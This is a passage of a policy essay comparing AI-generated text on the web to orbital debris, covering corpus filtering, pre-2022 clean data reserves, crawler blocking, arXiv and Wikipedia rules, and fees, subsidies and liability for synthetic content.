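Mistakes in crawling are harder to undo than mistakes in filtering. A developer who keeps the raw crawl can filter it again when better detectors appear, but a page that nobody collected may disappear from the web. Classifiers also score languages very differently. The DCLM classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, while another classifier favoured English. If Common Crawl used either one to choose pages, every developer who relied on the archive would inherit its bias. Ostendorff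 suggests reserving part of the crawl budget for broad exploration, though nobody has tested how well that would protect languages or regions that score poorly.

### Cleaning a copy and clearing an orbit

Filtering a corpus and removing debris both deal with existing pollution. A dead rocket stage is easy to identify but hard to reach, while the difficulty with synthetic text is recognizing it, since deleting it from a corpus is easy. Removing another country's satellite also requires that country's permission, whereas developers can delete pages from their own copy of the data without asking anyone.

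The larger difference is that a developer keeps the whole benefit of its filtering. In the earlier example, an operator that spent $2 million on removing a dead satellite would get back only $100,000 in avoided damage. A developer will spend $2 million on filtering whenever the improvement to its model is worth more than that, so filtering needs no treaty or subsidy to get started.

Filtering cleans only a developer's copy of the web, so readers still find the synthetic pages online, and so do chatbots that search the web before answering. Removing a satellite, by contrast, makes orbit safer for everyone. Each developer that crawls the web also has to clean its own copy, so fifty developers may pay for the same work. That work is never finished, because old detectors can miss text from new models, whereas a satellite has to be removed only once.

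In orbit, a few heavy objects create much of the danger, so removing well-chosen ones could reduce the risk considerably. Synthetic text has some large clusters, such as the 18 sites that share one owner, but most of it is scattered across small sites that a developer has to judge one at a time.

The remaining contamination mainly harms developers with weaker filters. A large company can afford a good commercial detector or build its own. A university or small company may have to rely on a cheap detector that misses text from the newest models, or on a free corpus that nobody has checked for synthetic text. Developers working in smaller languages are even worse off, because Open Pangram misses more synthetic text outside English. The developers best able to press for a cleaner web may have the least reason to do so, because their own copies are already fairly clean.

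## Keeping clean reserves and sharing them

A developer who cannot afford a good filter can avoid most synthetic text by training on a clean reserve, a collection of web pages saved before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Parts of such a reserve already exist, and some researchers want a public body to complete it and open it to every developer.

People often compare old text to low-background steel. Steelmakers blow air or oxygen through molten iron, so after the first nuclear explosions in 1945, radioactive particles from the air got into new steel and made it unsuitable for some very sensitive instruments. Scientists turned to older steel, including some from the German fleet that Admiral Ludwig von Reuter sank in 1919. Landymore's *ChatGPT Has Already Polluted the Internet* reports that Maurice Chiodo, of the University of Cambridge, called the sinking the "greatest contribution to nuclear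 medicine in the world". On 5 December 2022, less than a week after ChatGPT's release, the programmer and artist Kyle McDonald applied the comparison to data, according to *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media’s Most Valuable Asset* (2025).

The steel shortage was milder than the story suggests. Lab News' *Lab Babble* points out that scientists need little of the old steel, that its price reflected the difficulty of retrieving it, and that steelmakers can now produce clean metal. The air has also recovered. Fallout added about 4% to background radiation at its peak and began to decline in 1963, when a treaty banned atmospheric nuclear tests. By 2008 the excess had shrunk by about 95%, whereas the synthetic share of the web is still rising.

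Anyone can copy text, so a thousand developers can train on the same page from 2019, whereas a steel plate can shield only one detector at a time. Orbit has no equivalent, because a satellite needs the actual region it flies through to be clear. The accumulation experiments showed that old text also keeps much of its value when newer text is added to it.

### Reserves that already exist

The largest free reserve is Common Crawl's collection of old snapshots. Common Crawl has given its data away for 18 years and crawls several billion new pages a month. According to Press Gazette, The New York Times said in its lawsuit against OpenAI that the archive made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix.

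The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, has saved web pages since 1996, and its Wayback Machine lets visitors see old versions of them. Much of what it saves would otherwise be lost. The Archive cites 2024 Pew research that found 38% of pages from 2013 had disappeared a decade later, as had about a quarter of all pages sampled across the decade. One of the Archive's data scientists found that it had preserved roughly 15% of the vanished pages, or about four of every 100 pages sampled.

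However, the Archive is a poor source of training data because it serves human readers. It limits the speed of bulk downloads and blocks them entirely for some sites, as The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* explains.

Books and newspapers are useful because libraries can check the date of a printed copy. Companies control access to much of this material, too. Noroozian and colleagues cite research on companies that claim exclusive rights to use digitised public-domain books for AI training. News publishers want to sell their back catalogues as training data, according to The Conversation's *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026).

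Web pages are harder to date, because a site owner can put any date on a page. A copy that an independent archive captured in 2021 is much better evidence of a page's age, so a reserve should keep the capture record with the text. Researchers also need such reserves to measure how often detectors mistake human writing for AI text.

### The case for a right to clean data

John Burden, Maurice Chiodo, Herbert Zech and five co-authors argue in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology that clean data gives established AI companies an advantage that newcomers may be unable to buy. Anyone who crawled the web before 2022 has almost purely human text, and each later crawl contains more model output. The companies with the most popular chatbots also produce the most synthetic text, so their success makes the web a worse source of training data for later competitors.

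Private data adds to the advantage that old web pages give. Companies that run e-mail, messaging or grammar-checking services hold huge amounts of human writing that no public crawl contains. Chatbot providers also receive new human writing every day as users type questions and rate the answers. A newcomer needs those users to build a good model but can't attract them without one.

Burden and his co-authors accept that nobody knows how badly contamination will affect future models. They argue that lawmakers should act as a precaution, before any damage appears, because it would be hard to reverse.

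European competition law gives newcomers a few ways to demand data. Authorities can act against a contract that stops a publisher from licensing its archive to anyone else, and they can make shared access to data a condition of a merger. But often a company simply refuses to share, and there is no contract or merger to challenge. The newcomer must then prove that the company dominates its market, that the refusal keeps others from the data, and that nothing justifies the refusal. The company can cite copyright, trade secrets or privacy in its defence. Even a newcomer that won might not get a copy of the data, because courts have not yet settled what form access should take.

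Germany adopted a rule for such claims in 2021, but it has not yet proved effective. Burden and colleagues suspect that start-ups funded by venture capital do not want to depend on a long lawsuit against a much richer company. The EU's AI Act does little to help, because its data-quality duties apply to AI developers and not to those who hold the data.

They therefore propose a data trustee, perhaps an international organisation, that would store whatever pre-2022 text still exists and add new text that it could verify as human. Holders of large clean datasets would have to give newcomers access at a reasonable price. Developers would pay a royalty to train on the data, and the main contributors would receive part of the money. Access for non-commercial research would be cheap or free. One precedent is the Nagoya Protocol, an agreement on sharing the benefits of using genetic resources.

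### How much of the old web newcomers can use

The argument is weakest for public web pages. The archive that supplied much of GPT-3's training data is free, so a new company could download its crawls from 2019. It could probably use later crawls too, because Burden and his co-authors think text from 2024 may be clean enough. Projecting Visokay and colleagues' August 2026 estimate back at the growth rate they measured suggests that about 11% of pages were synthetic at the start of 2025. Filtering those crawls with a detector that has Open Pangram's error rates on English text would cut the synthetic share to between 3% and 4%.

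Chiodo's claim to The Register that cleaning up the data would be "prohibitively expensive, probably impossible" seems too pessimistic for a developer's private copy. Many developers could afford the cheaper detector in He and Govindan's study, and a crawl from 2024 contains no text from the recent models whose writing that detector misses.

Copyright is a bigger obstacle. The New York Times counted at least 16 million records of its content in Common Crawl and asked for their removal in July 2023, according to PPC Land. A reporter for The Atlantic still found many Times articles there in November 2025. Common Crawl's director replied that nobody can edit the archive's published files without breaking them, Search Engine Journal reports. The organisation instead filters the articles' addresses out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools. In June 2026, publishers demanded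 that it stop scraping their sites and delete the articles it had archived.

Newcomers can thus still obtain much of the old news, but at some legal risk. Common Crawl now publishes a registry of sites that have asked for exclusion, so a developer who uses their pages would find it hard to plead ignorance. According to a publishers' letter that PPC Land describes, Common Crawl's terms require AI users to cover its losses if their use leads to a claim. Early developers trained many of their models before most of these objections, and they can keep using those models because a trained model generally still works after its developer loses access to the data, as the law firm Sidley (2026) notes.

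European copyright law gives research and heritage institutions more freedom to build a reserve of text than it gives commercial developers. Aalto University explains that research organisations and cultural heritage institutions may mine text for scientific research if they have lawful access to it. Everyone else may mine text only where the rights holder has not opted out. A national library could therefore probably build a reserve for researchers, but a start-up that wanted to sell a model would have to leave out any opted-out text or get a licence for it.

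Privacy makes the most valuable private collections hard to share. A right of access to old e-mails would help newcomers but reduce the privacy of the people who wrote them. For sensitive data, Burden and his co-authors suggest federated learning, in which the holder keeps the text and shares only changes to the model. This reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a model can memorise passages and repeat them.

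Security would be a lasting concern for any central store. Old steel on the seabed endangers almost nobody, but a thief could copy a data trustee's whole collection, or an attacker could secretly add false text to it. To help protect against tampering, though not leaks, the trustee could keep copies in several countries and publish a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

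Early developers seem to have an advantage, but it comes mostly from private data, a large user base and having trained before publishers objected. A trustee that only stored old web pages would largely duplicate Common Crawl. The trustee would add more if it could obtain licences that newcomers cannot afford on their own.

### Why old text is not enough

Unlike steel from 1919, a reserve of text goes out of date. One that ends in 2022 contains nothing about later events, laws, medicines or software, and it misses later changes in language. A model trained in 2030 on this reserve alone would be more than seven years behind.

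Mixing old and new text is a partial answer. If half of a corpus comes from before late 2022 and half from a recent crawl that is 8.5% synthetic after filtering, as in the earlier example, only about 4% of the whole corpus is synthetic. But the corpus still depends on new human writing to cover events since 2022, so people have to keep producing such writing and developers have to be able to find it.

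Question-and-answer sites show why the supply may shrink. Activity on Stack Overflow had already fallen when chatbots had far fewer users than they do now. Someone who once asked a programming question in public may now ask a chatbot, and the exchange stays on the company's servers. Some of the lost questions were probably repeats that added little, but others would have been the first public record of a new bug and its solution. Noroozian and colleagues expect AI summaries in search results to make this worse, because sites with fewer visitors also attract fewer contributors.

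Wikipedia's volunteers still write in public and have rules limiting AI-written text, but research that Noroozian and colleagues cite found a growing amount of AI-generated content there. Checking this content takes time, and editions in small languages have few editors. Those editions are also among the few large sources of text in their languages, so developers cannot easily replace them.

### Sites that shut crawlers out

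Some owners of human writing are now closing their sites to crawlers. In May 2026 Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, began disallowing all bots by default on its consumer news sites (Deck, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*). The Journal makes exceptions for more than 60 bots, including three from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones' parent company, News Corp.

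This strict approach is still rare. Among 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites, about 2% disallow all bots by default, and most of the others name only a fraction of the known AI bots in their robots.txt files. Crawlers can also ignore these files, so publishers are trying stronger methods. The magazine group People Inc. blocks bots technically, and the number of different bots it blocked rose from 2,000 to more than 30,000 when it began doing so by default. *Publishers to bill AI firms for unwanted scraping* (Ponsford, 2026) reports that others are adding contracts to their site terms that allow crawling only for search, and plan to bill AI companies that scrape for other purposes.

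If the sites that close are mostly human-written, the open web becomes more synthetic. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, cite research showing that more valuable content, which is usually human-made, is more likely to be held back. The overall synthetic share rises only modestly at first. If 24 of every 100 pages are synthetic and a tenth of the human pages close, the synthetic share of the pages still open rises to 26%. If a quarter close, it rises to about 30%. Losing particular kinds of writing, such as professional news reporting, could matter much more than these figures suggest.

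The closures also affect future reserves. By April 2026, 241 sites were blocking the Internet Archive's crawler, according to Fortune (2026). In May, the journalism site Nieman Lab counted more than 340 local news outlets that limited the Archive's access, a figure that Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) repeats. Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Archive instead of paying for them. None of the publishers Nieman Lab interviewed could name a company that had done so, and the Wayback Machine's director calls the fear unfounded. But the Guardian's head of business affairs was right that a large, orderly database would be an obvious target.

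A publisher can keep its own articles but could revise them later. If no outsider saved a copy of a page in 2026, a developer in 2036 will have only the publisher's word that the text is original. As a compromise, the Archive could save articles now and release them to the public after an agreed number of years.

As sites close to crawlers, the advantage shifts from companies that crawled early to companies that can pay. A licence for recent journalism solves both problems with a reserve, because the text is new and its publisher can say who wrote it. Only a few developers can afford many such licences, and if the licences are exclusive, other developers cannot buy the text.

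### Paying for and governing a shared reserve

No single developer has much reason to fund a source of human writing that everyone can use. Suppose a public forum needs $10 million a year to keep going, and its text is worth $3 million a year to each of ten developers. The text is worth $30 million to them together, but any one of them would lose $7 million by paying alone. Each would rather let the others pay. An exclusive contract gives one developer a reason to pay more, but only because it denies the text to the other nine.

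A shared fund could solve this, with money from the data trustee's royalties or public spending. Noroozian and colleagues suggest an "AI commons" with public infrastructure for AI development, but they also note that it is hard to pay anyone for an encyclopedia or forum, because thousands of volunteers write it and no single owner can accept money on their behalf. Paying contributors by the word would also tempt people to submit model output. A fund would do better to pay for servers, moderators and archiving, which keep a community working without rewarding volume.

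Ostrom's eight features of lasting commons can be turned into rules for such a reserve. The second column sketches one possible set.

| Feature of lasting commons | Possible rule for a shared reserve |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on use | Developers register, and their crawlers state whether they collect for training, search or archiving |
| Rules that suit the resource | Reading is free, while bulk downloads and commercial training carry a fee |
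| Users help to change the rules | Volunteer editors, publishers, archivists and developers all elect board members |
| Monitors answer to users | The board hires auditors to inspect access logs and test new deposits for synthetic text |
| Penalties that start small | A first breach brings slower downloads, and repeated breaches bring suspension |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | A standing panel decides requests to remove text within a month |
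| Recognition by higher authorities | A copyright law lets the reserve hold text and states who may train on it |
| Small units inside larger ones | Each language community runs its own collection under common technical standards |

The first rule needs better technical standards. A robots.txt file can name individual crawlers, but it cannot reliably distinguish between purposes, because some crawlers collect pages for several purposes at once. Noroozian and colleagues want standards that at least distinguish AI training, search and archiving. A newspaper could then refuse training while still letting the Internet Archive save its pages.

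Penalties are the hardest part to make work, because the easy copying that makes a text reserve possible also weakens control over it. A fishing community can keep a rule-breaker's boat out of the water, but a developer who has already downloaded the reserve can keep using it after being suspended. The developer loses access only to new material, so the trustee's power over its users depends on how much new human writing it can keep adding.

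## Limiting and charging for what is published

Filters and reserves help developers work around synthetic text that is already online. Reducing the flow of new synthetic text would also help people who read the web and make it easier to find human writing for future reserves. Websites can limit what people publish on them, and some large sites already do. Governments could charge for synthetic text or make someone pay for the damage it causes. These charges and liability rules are still mostly ideas for text, but economists have worked out fees for using orbit, and a treaty has covered damage by satellites since 1972.

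### arXiv's cap on papers

arXiv is a free archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators look at each submission before it appears, so arXiv has the kind of gate that the open web lacks. It received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier, and these led to almost 9,000 support tickets. On 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and decides what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI.

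Submissions still rose 4.4% from September to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October's extra day accounts for about 3 percentage points of the rise, and submissions had already been growing by almost 3% a month. The cap made no visible difference to the total, though one month is a short trial.

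The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns submitting, as the science blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do. theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that rejected papers count towards the limit, which gives people a reason not to waste a submission. But although the cap can stop one person from sending ten papers, it doesn't stop thousands of people from each sending one more than they used to. If 21,076 people sent two papers each, that would be enough to reach October's total.

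The cap could still help the moderators. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said in a statement quoted by Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. If those authors now send fewer papers, moderators save time even while total submissions rise. Counting rejected papers and the hours spent on them would be a better test of the cap than counting submissions.

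A cap needs no detector, because it counts papers regardless of who or what wrote them. But it treats a padded paper and an important one alike, much as a limit on the number of satellites doesn't account for their size and altitude. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of new science on arXiv now depends on volunteers' time. A researcher whose AI tools run analyses overnight might well have more than two good results in a month.

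arXiv had already tightened its rules three times in the previous year. It stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened a year's ban for submitting AI slop. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested the reasoning behind the rule on reviews. It found that reviews did contain a higher proportion of AI text than other papers, but that the concern disappeared once it took account of how many papers of each type there were. A rule aimed at the type of document with the highest synthetic share can miss most of the synthetic text.

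### Bans on Stack Exchange and Wikipedia

The clearest evidence that a private rule can reduce synthetic text comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Some of its communities banned AI-generated answers. *The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (2026) compared them with communities that had no ban, counting an answer as synthetic if a detector gave it a likelihood above 90%. The two groups had similar rates of synthetic answers before the ban, but afterwards the rate was significantly lower in the communities with a ban, though not zero. The comparison group makes this stronger evidence than a before-and-after count. However, the detector was built for ChatGPT and earlier models, and users who disguised their AI answers would also have lowered the measured rate.

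English Wikipedia has gone further in stages. In August 2025 it let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the reasoning that editors must be able to delete bogus articles as quickly as people can generate them. A later guideline banned only new articles written from scratch by AI. In March 2026 editors extended the ban to new text in existing articles, according to Adair (2026), *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. German Wikipedia had adopted a broad ban a month earlier, with almost two-thirds of voters supporting it, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

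Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models allows editors to use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing if they review the changes and the model adds no content of its own. Editors can also use a model to translate articles from Wikipedias in other languages, under separate rules. The guideline warns that some people naturally write like a language model, so style alone is not enough evidence to punish an editor.

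No one has yet isolated the effect of the March ban. *Generative AI and Wikipedia* (2026) has the most useful figures. It comes from Wiki Education, a non-profit that teaches students to write for Wikipedia, and reports that the share of students' text flagged as AI-generated peaked in spring 2025 and then fell to just above 10%. The fall began with training and automatic e-mail alerts in the autumn term of 2025, months before the ban, so the ban cannot have caused it. Wiki Education also admits that it has no good way to measure how much AI text its detector misses. Some students may have learned to avoid detection rather than to write without a chatbot.

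After an alert, staff remove the flagged text if it is in a live article, then ask the student to quote the source passage that supports each claim. If the student can do so, the text may go back. The detector only flags passages to check, and the decision to restore them depends on evidence that a person can verify. Chatbot text often fails this test because it cites real sources that do not contain the claim.

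The open web has no such rule about sources and no editors to enforce one. Even on Wikipedia, checking takes a lot of work. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) describes research in which language models made complex tasks easier for contributors, but editors had to verify the results. It also finds that AI rules have developed unevenly across languages. The Wikipedia editions with the fewest editors are the least able to enforce a ban.

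### Google and the reward for mass publishing

Google can make publishing less profitable, though it does not decide what people may publish. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "scaled content abuse", which means creating many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than to help users. The rule applies to content "no matter how it's created", so it covers pages written by poorly paid people as well as by chatbots. Gizmodo reports that sites that break the rule can rank lower or disappear from results. Google's current spam policy also covers attempts to manipulate the AI-written answers in its search results.

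For a site that depends on search traffic, losing its ranking works like a heavy fine. After a spam update in August 2026, some owners of sites full of AI articles reported very large losses of search traffic. Return On Now (2026), a marketing blog, calls these reports anecdotal and notes that Google has not said the update targeted AI text. The search consultancy GSQi describes one site that disappeared from the results for more than 14,000 queries. Long passages at the bottom of its pages scored 97% or higher on an AI detector, but the site also broke a rule on thin pages of affiliate links, so those passages may not be why it disappeared.

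The studies of prevalence give mixed evidence on whether Google's rule works. The plateau that Graphite found in new articles is consistent with a search engine discouraging mass publishing. But the stock that Visokay and colleagues measured grew fastest after January 2025, when the rule had been in force for most of a year. Much of that growth was on the sites of small businesses, which may use a chatbot to describe their services without trying to manipulate anyone, and the rule was never meant to stop that. A page that drops out of search results also stays online, where crawlers can still collect it.

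### How an orbital-use fee works

A fee lets people decide whether to pollute but makes them pay for the harm to others. Economists call a fee equal to that harm a Pigovian tax. In the earlier example of the dead satellite, removal cost its owner $2 million, and $9.9 million of the expected damage fell on other operators. A fee of $9.9 million for leaving it in orbit would make removal the cheaper choice.

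Rao, Burgess and Kaffine (2020), in *Orbital-use fees could more than quadruple the value of the space industry*, applied this idea to low Earth orbit. Companies keep launching satellites as long as each new one earns a profit, and they ignore the collision risk it adds for everyone else. The proposed fee is a yearly charge on each satellite equal to the cost of that risk.

Suppose 10,000 satellites worth $20 million each are in orbit, and one more raises each one's chance of destruction by one in ten million a year. The fleet is worth $200 billion, so the right fee is the expected damage of $20,000 a year. With 20,000 satellites in orbit, the same added risk would cause $40,000 in expected damage, so the fee has to rise as orbits fill. Rao and colleagues project that it would increase by 14% a year and reach about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. They estimate that the industry would then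 be worth around $3 trillion, compared with around $600 billion without the fee, because operators would launch fewer satellites and lose less to collisions.

This projected gain assumes that all countries charge the same fee. If one charged less, operators would have a reason to move there. No launching state seems to charge such a fee yet. In 2024, Nomura and colleagues listed it among possible policies, along with fees for producing debris and a fixed number of orbital slots. They also cited a proposed tax of $131.93 million per satellite. At Rao and colleagues' rate for 2040, an operator would pay about $1.2 million for a satellite that stayed up for five years, less than a hundredth of that tax. The two figures come from different models, but such a wide gap would make it hard to defend any particular fee.

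Nomura and colleagues add that debris would continue to multiply even if a tax reduced the number of satellites. A fee affects new launches, but nobody is left to respond to it for the rocket stages already in orbit.

### Pricing a synthetic page

The same reasoning gives a rough fee for a synthetic web page. If fifty developers each ran a detector on it, the checks would together cost about one cent with Binoculars and at least $3.30 with Pangram's commercial detector, at the prices He and Govindan reported. The fee should also cover the harm from pages that detectors miss, which nobody can yet estimate in dollars.

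A per-page fee of one cent would probably cost more to collect than it raised. A fee of $3.30 would add almost $1 million to the cost of the 290,000 posts on the 18 linked sites described earlier, but only $33 to the cost of a plumber's ten-page website. Such a fee could deter mass publishing while barely affecting small users, if someone could collect it.

The comparison with orbit fails when it comes to collecting the charge, because a regulator would need a detector to know which pages to charge for. In the earlier example of a million pages, a regulator using a detector with Open Pangram's error rates on English text would send 172,800 bills for synthetic pages and 34,200 for human-written ones, so about one bill in six would be wrong.

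The right fee for text might also fall over time, because the cost of checking would drop to a fiftieth if an archive checked each page once and shared the result. But in the regression theory of Dohmatob and colleagues, the lowest achievable error grows with the square of the synthetic share, so each extra page does more damage than the last, which is a reason for the fee to rise. Without measurements from real web corpora, a regulator could not know which effect was larger.

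### A subsidy for human text

Governments could instead pay for human writing. A charge has to find people who would prefer to stay hidden, whereas a subsidy gives human writers and their publishers a reason to come forward. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov (2026), in *The Economics of Model Collapse*, models a market in which producers sell human and synthetic data to AI developers. Synthetic data lowers the quality of later models, but market prices do not fully reflect this. The proposed remedy is a payment to developers for each unit of human data they use:

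s* = KL(q‖p) / (2κ)

- **s\*** is the best subsidy per unit of human data, in the model's own units of value.
- **p** is how often each kind of text occurs in human writing.
- **q** is how often AI models produce each kind, given how contaminated the market is.
- **KL(q‖p)**, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. To calculate it, one multiplies q by the natural logarithm of q/p for each kind of text and adds up the results. It is zero when q and p are identical.
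- **κ** is the harm to society from each unit of divergence. The paper sets it at 0.85.

Suppose 10% of human texts are about rare subjects and 90% about common ones, while models write 2% and 98%. Then:

KL(q‖p) = 0.02 × ln(0.02 / 0.10) + 0.98 × ln(0.98 / 0.90) = 0.051

s* = 0.051 / (2 × 0.85) = 0.030

Under the formula, if each unit of divergence did twice as much harm, κ would be 1.70 and the subsidy would fall to 0.015. But a payment meant to prevent harm should grow with the harm. The published derivation also does not clearly lead to the formula, since rearranging its terms would normally put κ in the numerator, not the denominator.

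The formula also puts little value on rare material, which the research on model collapse gives most reason to protect. If models stopped writing about the rare subjects, the subsidy would only rise from 0.030 to 0.062. If those subjects made up 1% of human writing instead of 10%, the subsidy would be 0.006.

The paper simulates the subsidy and several alternatives. The table shows quality relative to an unregulated market. The starting point is a market that already pays producers according to how much their data helps.

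| Policy | Synthetic share of data | Model quality | Gain in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further policy | 41% | 1.231 | – |
| Subsidy for human data | 22% | 1.218 | 0.031 |
| Mandatory disclosure of origin | 28% | 1.224 | 0.024 |
| Cap on royalties | 36% | 1.207 | 0.012 |
| Direct payments to producers | 39% | 1.198 | 0.008 |

Disclosure achieves about three-quarters of the subsidy's gain and, according to the paper, should cost less to run. But every policy in the table lowers model quality as well as the synthetic share. This seems to conflict with the paper's proposition that quality never improves as contamination rises.

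To support the theory, Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov ran a small experiment, retraining models over ten generations at five levels of contamination, which gave 50 observations. The logarithm of perplexity rose each generation by about 0.181 times the square of the synthetic share. The paper treats this rate as independent of the corpus and the type of model.

Wang's GPT-2 experiment suggests otherwise. For wholly synthetic text, the rule predicts that perplexity would reach 3.5 times its original level after seven generations, close to the 3.8 times Wang found. For half-synthetic text, it predicts a rise of 37%, but Wang measured 7%. In this test, at least, the rule greatly overstates the damage from mixed text, which is the realistic case.

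The model also assumes that buyers can detect where data came from and that nobody fakes its origin. One of Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov's theorems shows that if only sellers know the origin of their text, no scheme that relies on their reports can always produce the best outcome. If a detector caught 72% of synthetic pages, sellers would still collect the subsidy on the other 28%. Paying for human text is still reasonable where someone, such as a newspaper with employed reporters, can vouch for the writing, but the formula is not a sound basis for deciding how much to pay.

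### Liability in orbit

Fees and subsidies apply before anyone knows which item will do damage, while liability applies afterwards to whoever caused it. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state is responsible for a space object if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it, so several states can be responsible for the same object.

Under the convention, if a space object harms people or property on the ground, or an aircraft in flight, the launching state has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. In 1978 the Soviet satellite Kosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, and the Soviet Union later paid 3 million Canadian dollars in a settlement. If an object damages another object in space, the launching state has to pay only if the state or people it is responsible for were at fault.

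The convention does not define fault. When Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 collided in 2009, both were large, catalogued objects with known owners. The Russian satellite was dead and could not move out of the way, but no binding international rule had required anyone to remove it. No binding rule required the operator of the American satellite to manoeuvre either, although it could have done so. Each side could therefore blame the other, and neither government seems to have brought a claim under the convention.

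A claim for damage from a fragment too small to track would be harder still, because the victim might not know whose it was. The convention also has no court that can force a state to pay. A claims commission can hear a dispute, but its decision is binding only if the states have agreed that it will be. The American fine for Dish avoided all these problems because it was for breaking a licence commitment.

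### Proving harm from synthetic text

An AI developer who sued over contaminated training data would have to show that particular pages made its model worse. If the 290,000 posts on the 18 linked sites contained 1,000 tokens each, they would make up about 0.002% of a corpus the size of FineWeb. In Wang's experiment, even a 25% synthetic share raised perplexity by only about 3%. No test available today could isolate the effect of those 18 sites on a model.

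The developer would also have to explain why it took the pages without asking and failed to filter them out. The Liability Convention gives the strongest protection to people on the ground, who take no part in spaceflight and cannot avoid falling debris. A company that crawls the web is more like another satellite operator, because it has chosen to use a crowded resource, can partly protect itself, and may have supplied some of the pollution.

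Someone who deliberately publishes corrupted text to damage models, as Poison Fountain does, would be easier to accuse of fault. But the website's owner could reply that they had not invited the crawler.

Readers can suffer more direct harm, for example from a false accusation or dangerous medical advice. This harm comes from what a page says, so the same complaint could arise if a person had written it. Lawsuits could discourage careless publishing, but most of the build-up consists of ordinary pages that injure no particular reader.

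### Who should pay

Four groups help to put synthetic text online, and each would be a plausible target for a charge or a lawsuit.

| Who | Reason to make them pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Company that runs the model | It earns money from the output and can count it | Other people decide what to publish, and much of the output never goes online |
| Person who uses the model | They ask for the text | They are hard to identify and may only want private help |
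| Publisher of the page | It decides to put the text online and may profit from it | Someone has to prove that the text is synthetic |
| Company that hosts the page | It can take the page down | It rarely knows who or what wrote the page |

In principle, publishers should pay the charge because their decisions cause the external cost, but the evidence is too weak to bill millions of small publishers fairly. Making hosts liable would be easier to enforce, but a host that might have to pay for synthetic text would have a strong incentive to delete anything a detector flags, including human writing.

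A levy on companies that run large models would require the least proof, because they already know how much text they produce. A government could set it in proportion to output or revenue and spend the money on shared detection or a clean reserve. At commercial prices, fifty developers would save more than $3 billion by sharing one check of a billion pages instead of each running their own. The companies paying the levy would also benefit, because most of them train models on web text.

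Such a levy would raise money without doing much to discourage publishing. It would cost the same whether someone used a chatbot for a private letter or for a page designed to attract search traffic. People who ran open models on their own computers would pay nothing. Companies would probably pass the cost on to customers, so the levy would have to be small to avoid burdening uses that publish nothing on the web.

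### The cost to useful writing and free expression

Much AI-assisted writing is useful. AI helps people write in a second language and lets small organisations publish information they could not otherwise afford to produce. Avasthi's criticism of arXiv's cap is an example. Avasthi told Claude a series of complaints and ideas, had it organise them into a post, then argued with it and revised the draft. The post might well count as synthetic text under Visokay and colleagues' definition, although the argument came from Avasthi. A charge on synthetic pages would apply equally to this post and to one written only to catch search traffic.

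Limits set by private sites do less damage to free expression than a general charge would. A scientist who reaches arXiv's limit can put a third paper on a personal website, and someone who disagrees with Wikipedia's rules can write elsewhere. A government charge would apply wherever the person published. Writers might have to keep drafts to prove they wrote their own work, and anonymous writers might have to identify themselves to dispute a bill. People whose natural style resembles a model's would have to prove authorship more often than others. Wikipedia's refusal to punish editors on the evidence of style alone would be a sensible minimum for any public rule.

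A government could act against the worst mass publishing by banning fake authors on commercial sites, with penalties that grew with the number of pages. It would not need to determine whether AI wrote the text. The 18 linked sites published every post under an invented author's name, which investigators could establish without a detector. The ban would apply to such operators without restricting honest AI-assisted writing, but it would miss the many synthetic pages that name no author.
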